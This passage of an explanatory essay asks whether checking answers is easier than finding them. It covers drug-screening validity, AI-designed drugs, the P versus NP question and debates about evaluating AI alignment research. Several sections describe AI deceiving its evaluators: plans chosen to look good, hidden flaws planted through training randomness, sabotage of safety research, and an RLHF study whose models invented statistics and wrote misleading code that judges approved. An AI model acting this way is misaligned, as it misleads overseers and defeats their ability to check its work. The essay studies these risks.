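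Adding more tests of the same quality is a poor substitute for using a better one. In another of their examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with ρ = 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests with ρ = 0.7 find one for every 33, and three with ρ = 0.6 find one for every 70. Both combinations are also less precise than the single better test. A second test can even lower precision if its results correlate closely with the first test's but poorly predict results in patients, much as a panel of judges can do worse than one judge when they make the same mistakes.

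### Why the tests may have got worse

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests become less needed because they succeed. If an animal or laboratory model predicts human outcomes well, researchers use it to find effective drugs, and the disease then needs less research. The remaining diseases have poor models, which researchers keep using because they have nothing better. The average predictive validity of the models in use can therefore fall even as everything else in drug discovery improves.

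They contrast this with the mid-20th century, when researchers often tried compounds directly on patients. Those researchers tested few candidates and often ran the trials badly by modern standards, but one patient's response predicts other patients' responses very well.

The usual alternative explanation is that earlier researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this is close to circular, because people tend to infer how easy a drug was to find from how efficiently it was found. Their own explanation is more specific but also hard to test, because measuring ρ properly would mean giving people many drug candidates, including ones that had looked bad in the laboratory. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022) similarly argues that a test's validity is very hard to measure before projects succeed or fail.

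A company can't tell how high ρ is from how many of its drugs pass each stage. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) consider a study that a drug has a 39% chance of passing whether ρ is high or low. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance that a passing drug is worth developing by 18%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5%. The second gain is probably so small because the study isn't very selective, so most passing drugs would be mediocre even if the test were perfect.

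### A billion molecules and their artefacts

Scannell and Bosley's main model uses normal distributions, which leave out artefacts. Artefacts can ruin a large search even when a test correlates highly with the truth. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) looked for artefacts in docking. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of different sizes to see how the best scores changed as the library grew.

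Scores among the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size. The very best score improved faster than the others, but these top molecules scored well because of errors in the software's approximations rather than because they fit the protein unusually well. Some would have had to bend into shapes that real molecules resist, while others had the wrong electrical charges or misplaced hydrogen atoms. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had misplaced hydrogen atoms.

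This gets worse as libraries grow if the laboratory's budget doesn't grow with them, even when the share of artefacts stays the same. Suppose 0.001% of molecules are artefacts and all of them score above every genuine candidate. A library of one million then contains 10 artefacts, and a library of one billion contains 10,000. If a laboratory can afford to make and test the top 100 molecules, artefacts take up 10 of those places with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one.

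Researchers can correct the software once someone has found the error, but artefacts this rare seldom appear in the small trial runs they do beforehand. The artefacts also differ from protein to protein. For example, strained shapes were the main problem for a dopamine receptor but not for the sigma-2 receptor.

Lyu and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require knowing what the errors are. A laboratory can test 20 molecules from each of five ranges instead of the top 100: ranks 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000. In the example with 10,000 artefacts, the artefacts fill the first three ranges, so the 40 molecules tested from the last two are all genuine candidates. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations of large libraries, this method cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

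A molecule ranked 500,000th may be almost as likely to bind as one ranked near the top. For two of the proteins, researchers had earlier tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores. The share that bound rose as scores improved, up to a certain point, and then levelled off. In a very large screen, hundreds of thousands of molecules can score better than that point.

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) provides some evidence that larger libraries help. It compared two searches for molecules that block beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy some antibiotics. In the earlier search, researchers docked 99 million molecules and tested 44. In the later one, they docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The hit rate doubled, the hits were more potent, and the researchers found fifty times as many, although much of the increase in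 number must come from testing 35 times as many molecules. The comparison is somewhat shaky because the earlier search tested only 44 molecules, and hit rates in smaller samples of the 1,521 were unstable until the samples included several hundred.

*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar improvement from a library of 7 million molecules to one of 2.6 billion. The larger library produced molecules that activated or suppressed the receptor at low concentrations, while none of the hits from the smaller one had a measurable effect of this kind. The comparison has a similar weakness, because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

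These results are compatible with the 98% figure. Artefacts are concentrated at the very top of the ranking, and in Lyu and colleagues' screens they almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000 molecules. Below those ranks, a larger library does contain more and better molecules. Researchers can find them by testing many molecules, checking the top ones for known errors or spreading their choices across ranks. Someone who synthesises only the 100 molecules with the best scores may get nothing but artefacts, and a larger library makes that more likely.

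A hit in these studies means only that a compound acts on a protein in the laboratory, which is one of the early steps in developing a drug.

### Drug pairs proposed by GPT-4

Language models can propose treatments from what they have read, without docking any molecules. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for pairs of drugs that would kill breast cancer cells from the standard MCF7 line without harming a line of non-cancerous breast cells. The drugs had to be affordable and preferably already approved, and each pair would ideally work better than either drug alone.

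GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of drugs, all used to treat conditions other than cancer. One pair combined a drug for alcoholism with one for high cholesterol. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature. They tested each pair at a range of doses and gave it a synergy score, which is positive if the combination has a larger effect than either drug alone.

Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores, and three of those scored higher than both established cancer treatments that GPT-4 had picked for comparison. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs it proposed had positive scores. The researchers also retested three of the original positive pairs, and all three were positive again.

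At face value, this is a far better base rate than the one in 1,000 on the physician's list, but the researchers didn't test random pairs of the same drugs, so nobody knows how many of the successes were due to GPT-4's choices. Twelve of the 18 drugs it used were toxic to the cancer cells on their own, at least at high doses. This suggests that GPT-4 (or the literature it learned from) was better than chance at picking individual drugs, but it is weaker evidence about the choice of pairs.

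The other problem is that the synergy score measures whether two drugs reinforce each other in a dish, which can be quite different from whether they help a patient. One of the comparison treatments combined fulvestrant and palbociclib, both approved for breast cancer. Its score was negative, and nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs scored higher, including a diabetes drug combined with an antifungal. A high score is a reason to run the next experiment, but it isn't enough to justify prescribing the pair.

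GPT-4 also explained why each pair should work, but its explanations were a poor guide to which pairs would score well. The best score in the first round went to itraconazole, an antifungal, combined with atenolol, a blood pressure drug. GPT-4's explanation was that itraconazole disrupts the cell membrane. The drug does this in fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells don't make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells produce ergosterol, it answered no. A pharmacologist who chose among the pairs by reading the explanations would have had good reason to reject the one with the highest score. The researchers retested three pairs but not this one, so its score may have been luck.

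### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis that Takeda bought from Nimbus for $4 billion. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71% and 69% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on a placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an existing drug. In a later trial against a more similar drug, deucravacitinib, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (HealthDay's *EADV* (2026)). Takeda says the agency's decision is due in the first quarter of 2027.

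Zasocitinib clearly works, but it is debatable how much credit AI deserves. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls it AI-designed. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Zasocitinib acts on TYK2, the same protein as deucravacitinib, so researchers already had good evidence that blocking it helps patients. They only needed computers to help find a better molecule.

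Rentosertib is a harder test, because AI chose the target as well. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick out the protein TNIK as a cause of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The physician leading the trial, quoted in Insilico Medicine (2026), says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Both groups were small, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years. The phase 3 trial, which began in September 2026, will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks.

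Several other candidates have failed. Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, did not get beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 had limited efficacy and that Exscientia abandoned a programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach did not work well. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, the developers of DSP-1181, another AI-designed drug, dropped it even though it looked safe in phase 1.

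A list of successes and failures can't show whether AI improves the odds, so several reviews rely on a count by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in that count, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2, which is about average. With ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's more recent *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a somewhat better phase 2 rate of 45% for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the whole industry, though again from limited data.

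*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the contrast between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it and how long it stays in the blood, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. This fits Mellnik and Scannell's warning about pass rates, since a safe drug can still be ineffective.

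Even the phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that much of the data comes from their own announcements. These announcements may overstate the success rate, because companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures.

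### The final check

A phase 3 trial is the nearest thing in medicine to Lean's kernel, but it makes many more mistakes. Mellnik and Scannell's example uses a common statistical threshold, under which a drug with no effect passes 2.5% of the time. If the physician could run one such trial on each of her 1,000 treatments, about 25 useless ones would pass along with the one that works. Requiring each treatment to pass two independent trials, like the two main trials behind Takeda's application, would reduce the expected number of useless treatments that pass to 0.6, but every treatment that passed the first trial would need a second set of patients. Repeating a trial can also take years and may give a different result, unlike rechecking a formal proof, which takes some computing time and gives the same answer.

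Sometimes the final check also measures a proxy. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will compare how fast patients lose lung capacity. This is a reasonable measure for a lung disease, but the trial could succeed without showing that the drug helps patients live longer.

A generator that produced dramatically effective drugs would allow much smaller trials to show that they work, but not that they are safe. Suppose 12% of patients recover on a placebo. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that raises this to 14%, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 70%, as zasocitinib roughly does for psoriasis, about a dozen per group are enough. But a trial with a dozen patients on the drug would almost certainly miss a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. It takes about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

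Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to produce many treatments of this dramatic kind, and wants regulators to be ready to approve them faster. An article in Transformer contrasts his view with that of Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development and argues that making a drug more likely to work doesn't speed up proving that it works. Both have a point. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but finding out whether patients are still free of cancer after five years takes five years, no matter how good the drug is or how intelligent its designer.

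More intelligence can help with choosing which experiments to run, but according to the article it probably cannot replace them, because nobody knows the rules of human biology well enough to simulate a disease from first principles. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because it could learn from a large, well-organised collection of structures that biologists had already measured. No similar collection exists for how cancers progress in living patients, and building one takes as long as the cancers take to progress.

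The most promising way to save time is to find better proxies. If a blood test after three months reliably predicted survival after five years, a trial could finish in months. Amodei and Teslo both want measures like this, and AI could help find them. But a blood test is also a checker, and the only way to measure its predictive validity is to follow patients long enough to see who survives.

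## Whether checking is easier than finding in general

A machine can check in minutes a mathematical result that took weeks or centuries to find, but checking a single candidate from a list in medicine takes years. Many people still believe that checking is easier than finding in almost every field. If they are right, a model that generates candidate answers with little effort should be useful almost everywhere. They appeal partly to the conjecture in computer science that P ≠ NP and partly to everyday experience, and critics dispute both arguments.

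### What P ≠ NP implies

Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66 and 79 add up to exactly 150. There are 128 possible selections to try, but someone who proposes 14, 37, 41 and 58 can prove that the answer is yes with three additions. With 100 numbers, checking a selection takes at most 99 additions, while there are about 10^30 selections to try. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but if the numbers have many digits, the worst-case running time of every known method still grows exponentially with how many numbers there are.

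This problem is in a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Here the certificate is the selection. P is the class of problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The conjecture P ≠ NP is that some problems in NP are not in P. Nobody has proved it, but most computer scientists believe it.

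If the conjecture is true, no method can solve the selection problem in polynomial time for every list of numbers. Typical lists could still be easy, and the conjecture doesn't establish how much harder finding a selection is than checking one. As far as anyone knows, there is also no short way to prove, in general, that no selection from a long list adds up to the target.

A more basic objection, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the conjecture compares finding with checking only for problems that are easy to check, because that is how NP is defined. The conjecture is no reason to think that choosing a drug, for example, is one of those problems.

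### Programs that halt

Wentworth also has an example in which finding is easier than checking. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no method can decide for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads any program's text, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, so H cannot exist.

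A checker doesn't need a method that works for every program, because it only has to judge the one it receives. If that program has no loops or recursion, it is easy to see that it halts.

A checker can also send back any program that she can't follow. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, compares the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile is 6.0000001 inches tall would take very precise instruments, but the customer doesn't need them, because she can ask for a taller pile.

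Or she can demand a certificate that the program halts. If the program contains a loop, the programmer might point to a counter that starts at some whole number, falls by one on each pass and ends the loop at zero. Every halting program has a certificate, because a complete log of its run is one, but the log may be far too long to read.

These replies show that the halting example fails as an argument against delegating work, because a customer has no reason to accept an arbitrary program. They don't affect Wentworth's point about the definition of NP, so P ≠ NP still doesn't support the idea that checking is easy in general.

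The replies also rely on assumptions that can fail. For example, refusing a candidate protects the customer only if she knows she can't check it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it because they thought they had checked it, and eleven years passed before one of them found the mistake.

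Refusing unconfirmed candidates also does harm when correct ones are rare. Halting programs are plentiful, but the physician may have only one treatment that works, and she rejects it too if she refuses every treatment whose benefit she can't confirm by reading. The certificate she needs is a trial result, which a language model can't produce by writing.

### Air conditioners and contractors

Christiano bases his confidence mainly on experience. He notes that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they couldn't have come up with. Wentworth suspects that such examples are a biased sample, because people mostly delegate and trade things that are easy to check.

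In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that this disagreement explains most of the differences between his views on AI and Christiano's. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find a flaw he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice.

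His best-known example comes from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. A portable air conditioner had an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon despite a serious design flaw. Its single hose blows heated room air out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and don't notice the leak.

Official tests can also miss much of the problem. According to *Preregistration*, a later post in the same dispute, one official efficiency rating gives 80% of its weight to conditions where the leak does little harm because the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the indoor air. The post cites an estimate that single-hose machines with ratings 20–30% lower would have roughly zero efficiency when the outdoor air is 15°F warmer.

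Some readers replied that Wentworth had argued against a different claim from Christiano's. Hidden defects show that checking isn't easy, but Christiano claims that it is easier than making the thing. A buyer who overlooks the leak would do much worse if she tried to build her own air conditioner.

That reply is useful to someone deciding whether to buy or build, but less useful to someone with 1,000 candidates. That person needs a check accurate enough to pick out a rare right answer, however hard checking is compared with inventing one. The physician's laboratory test is far easier than discovering a drug, but its precision is at most 8.3%.

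Checking can also be hard when someone else is hired to do the work. Suppose Wentworth pays someone to write part of an app, receives a large amount of code, and wants to know that it does what he intended and has no security holes. Software can check code against a formal specification, but he thinks that writing the specification is often as much work as writing the code. He may also not know what to ask for. A good programmer makes code easy for others to understand and modify, which an inexperienced customer might never think to check. Wentworth believes that most expertise consists of knowing what to pay attention to, and that a customer therefore needs much of that expertise to judge the work.

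Christiano answers that the customer can get help. A security hole may be very hard to find, but once someone points it out, it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by using it to attack the program. He looked at some entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

This is a strong argument about individual flaws, but the customer can't use it to decide when to stop looking. Finding and fixing one hole doesn't show that there are no others. Like "no selection adds up to 150", the claim "this code has no holes" can be refuted by a single counterexample, but there may be no short proof that it is true.

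Makers also have the advantage that they can stay within designs they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. For instance, it is easy to write a harmless web page, but hard to be sure that a stranger's code is harmless. Many websites therefore let users post only in a simple notation for things like headings and links. Lean similarly requires proofs in a form that a small program can check. Restrictions like these work well if the right answer fits the permitted form, but no way of writing down a drug makes its effect on patients obvious.

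### What makes a task easy to check

If there is no general rule, it makes more sense to ask which tasks are easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples ranging from easy to hard. A solved Sudoku takes moments to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose and years to test.

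Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task, all about how people or software can check the answers. The table applies them to formal proofs, drugs and methods of AI *alignment*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even if it becomes more capable than they are.

| Property | Formal proof | New drug | Method for aligning a superhuman AI |
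|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, once they agree on the statement | Mostly | No, researchers disagree about what counts as progress |
| Checking takes seconds | Often, though very long proofs take longer | No, trials take years | No, and the system doesn't exist yet |
| Many answers can go through at once | Yes | Only with more patients | Only with more experts |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, for correctness | Imperfectly | Unknown |
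| Answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed | No | Yes, by size of benefit | Partly, by failure rates in current models |

Formal proofs lack the last property but are still the easiest of the three to check. Ranking matters more for guiding a search, because it shows whether one failed attempt is better than another. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly improves its own best attempts, works on problems with all five properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1.

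Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests can check a program faster than a person reading the code can. An answer key exists only if somebody already knows the answer, so it can't help with an unsolved question. Tests can still help with an unsolved question if someone knows what a solution should do.

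### Yudkowsky's claim that no sufficient plan is checkable

Alignment does badly on Wei's list, and a wrong answer that passes the check could be disastrous. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that no output of an advanced AI is both checkable by humans and sufficient to make the world safe.

Yudkowsky argues that making one system safe isn't enough, because other developers will be able to build a dangerous one within a few years. Somebody therefore has to do something drastic enough to stop them all. If people already knew how to do this safely, they wouldn't need the AI, so the plan must depend on something the AI knows and they don't. This means they can't work out all the plan's effects themselves, and a deceptive AI could choose a plan because it looks good to them. They also can't learn from a failure, because he expects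 the first serious one to kill everybody.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people cannot check a plan because they could not have devised it. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, yet a reader can use some algebra to check the one that AI found. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that a plan has to work in the real world, which is much harder to calculate than a polynomial. He observes that people in the thirteenth century could not have understood from an air conditioner's design why the air comes out cold.

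They could, however, have built one and felt the air. Much of the argument therefore assumes that there will be only one try. If people can test a plan safely on a small scale, they don't need to foresee all its effects. Yudkowsky responds that some dangerous behaviour may first appear in systems powerful enough to succeed at it, so safe tests would miss it. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the AI knowing more than its users.

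Yudkowsky thinks a solution to alignment could be understandable. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. They could trust that textbook because of where it came from, but if an AI wrote something that looked just like it, they would have to judge the contents.

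### Leike's case for evaluation

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, was much more hopeful in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He proposed that AI produce most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. The AI would only have to make faster progress than people can alone, not solve the whole problem. He assumes that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields, that alignment research resembles those fields, and that people can discard whatever they can't evaluate.

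He supports the general principle with examples from NP, sports and phones. Spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and phones are far easier to compare than to build. His evidence from research is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have agreed 62.5% of the time.

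The weakest premise is that alignment research resembles Leike's other examples. A football match has a score, and a phone's owner soon finds out how long the battery lasts. But nobody can observe whether a method will control a system that doesn't exist yet. Nutritional supplements, one of Leike's own exceptions, are a closer comparison. Buyers can't measure what is in them or easily tell whether they work, and the market is full of poor products.

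Leike accepts that his examples don't prove that checking is easier than finding for alignment, and that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For instance, a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

He also argues, without relying on comparisons, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be stuck too, because someone who found the solution could not convince anyone else that it worked. A comment in *can an ai do our alignment homework for us* similarly points out that if institutions can't check human safety work even with plenty of time, a long pause in AI development won't solve the problem either.

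Critics in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 discussion of Leike's plan, answered that people are convinced too easily and might accept bad proposals as well as good ones. People who evaluate a colleague's proposal can also usually assume that the colleague was trying to get it right. Their success in evaluating human research may therefore depend partly on trust in the source, which they might not have with an AI.

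Wentworth argued in the same discussion that only a small fraction of the proposals that look good are good. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible texts look like promising alignment proposals and 2^100 of those would work, one picked at random has about a one in 10^30 chance of working, and selecting more strictly for appearance won't help.

Christiano objected that the same count would be a reason to reject every human proposal, however skilled the reviewers were. He is right that counting texts proves little, because a generator doesn't pick them at random. But Wentworth's worry becomes much more serious if developers train the model to win reviewers' approval, because training may then favour proposals that win approval without being good, an example of Goodhart's law.

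Leike doubts the strongest version of his claim, that people can reject every bad proposal unaided. He hopes that people with AI assistants will be better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) describes assistants that point out possible flaws for people to confirm. This could be enough for research whose flaws people would recognise once they saw them. He admits that it is hard to know which proposals are of that kind.

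Wentworth points out that if safety requires even one property that nobody can check, such as the absence of strategic deception, then checking all the other properties doesn't make the system safe. One reply was that deception takes many forms, and that finding the simpler ones gives developers evidence about how likely their training is to produce the rest. That evidence is useful but weakest for a system that is good at hiding its deception.

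### Carlsmith's division of the research

Much of the disagreement is about alignment research as a single activity, but Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides it by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on tests. Anthropic has already had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures of this kind. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments and test their interpretations with new ones. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate this work about as well as biology or physics, and experiments on AI models are often much faster.

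Carlsmith calls the remainder conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes theories of how future systems might fail and overall strategies for making them safe. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, despite its originality, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. Carlsmith compares conceptual alignment research to philosophy and futurism, in which experts often disagree for a long time.

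He also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because few people could invent one so consistent. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi from one would be weaker evidence. If people can't judge an AI's research directly, they can still study how the AI behaves on easier tasks or try to find out what it is aiming at.

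Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how conceptual work is evaluated. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of assistance help people find the mistakes. He aims for an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than a superintelligence.

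The plan works only if people can evaluate the experimental work and that work is enough to produce a trustworthy AI researcher. It also requires that the AI is not secretly sabotaging the research, or that people can detect or work around the sabotage. Carlsmith treats all these conditions as uncertain. The weakest premise is probably that evaluation methods that work when somebody knows the answer will also work when nobody does. He acknowledges that such tests are harder to run in philosophy and futurism, the fields most like conceptual alignment research.

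A critic in the LessWrong discussion *can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The critic had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different figures, so someone has to decide which measurement answers the question. Carlsmith agreed that results need interpretation, but noted that scientists can test an interpretation with further experiments. If ordinary science does depend on conceptual work, companies have a commercial reason to develop AI that is good at it.

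Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, because many alignment tasks have no clear criteria and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. This could happen in a *safety case*, the overall argument that a system is safe to use. Carlsmith classes safety cases as at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different results into one judgement of the risk. People could therefore check every experiment correctly and still be wrong about whether to switch the system on.

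## How well people judge answers beyond their own ability

Arguments about whether people could check an AI's alignment research mostly rely on comparisons with other fields. A more direct test is to show people answers whose quality the experimenters know, or will learn later, and count how often people judge them correctly. Only a few such experiments exist, and most concern programming, reading comprehension or research on AI, where it is relatively easy to find out who was right.

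Judges can go wrong because they have too little time, lack the necessary knowledge, or find a wrong answer convincing. The cause matters because extra time won't help a judge who needs a fact that nobody knows yet.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the people's ideas.

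They were partly guessing, because nobody had tried the ideas yet. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea on a topic they had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and described their results in a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

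| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before testing and lower on all four afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. Poor execution is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for following the original idea and for code quality.

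The scores before testing mostly correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Reading an idea therefore seems to be a poor way to predict how it will score after testing, and someone who ranks 1,000 ideas by reading them may do little better than picking one at random. But these correlations are imprecise because they come from so few projects.

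The later scores are also opinions, although these reviewers could see experimental results. And the study covers only ideas that one person could test within three months.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to get high scores from it. Goodhart's law suggests that this will also favour wrong answers that people mistake for right ones.

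Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Each task had 250 questions. The judges saw answers from before and after the training but didn't know which were which.

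Training made the judges approve more answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. The table shows the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

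In the first version of the reading task, judges were wrong about 58.5% of the trained model's answers overall, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to academic journals, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests a judge wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's mistake was easy for judges to find.

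Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't reward correct answers. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to sound convincing.

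When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model that could read whole passages, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original version. They tested this only with the general reward model and did not repeat the human judging. The missing text may not fully explain the original result, because when they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, it learned very little but did not repeat the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy.

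The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it is better evidence about the judges, who did accept more of the wrong answers. The flawed training resembles a needle search in one respect, because a model that earns approval for answering a question far beyond its ability is in much the same position as one that hasn't seen the passage.

### Auditing long reports

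Kosmos, an AI agent from Edison Scientific, analyses a data set for up to 12 hours and writes scientific reports about it. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) estimate that a scientist would need about four months to do the same reading and analysis, so hardly anyone would check a run by redoing it.

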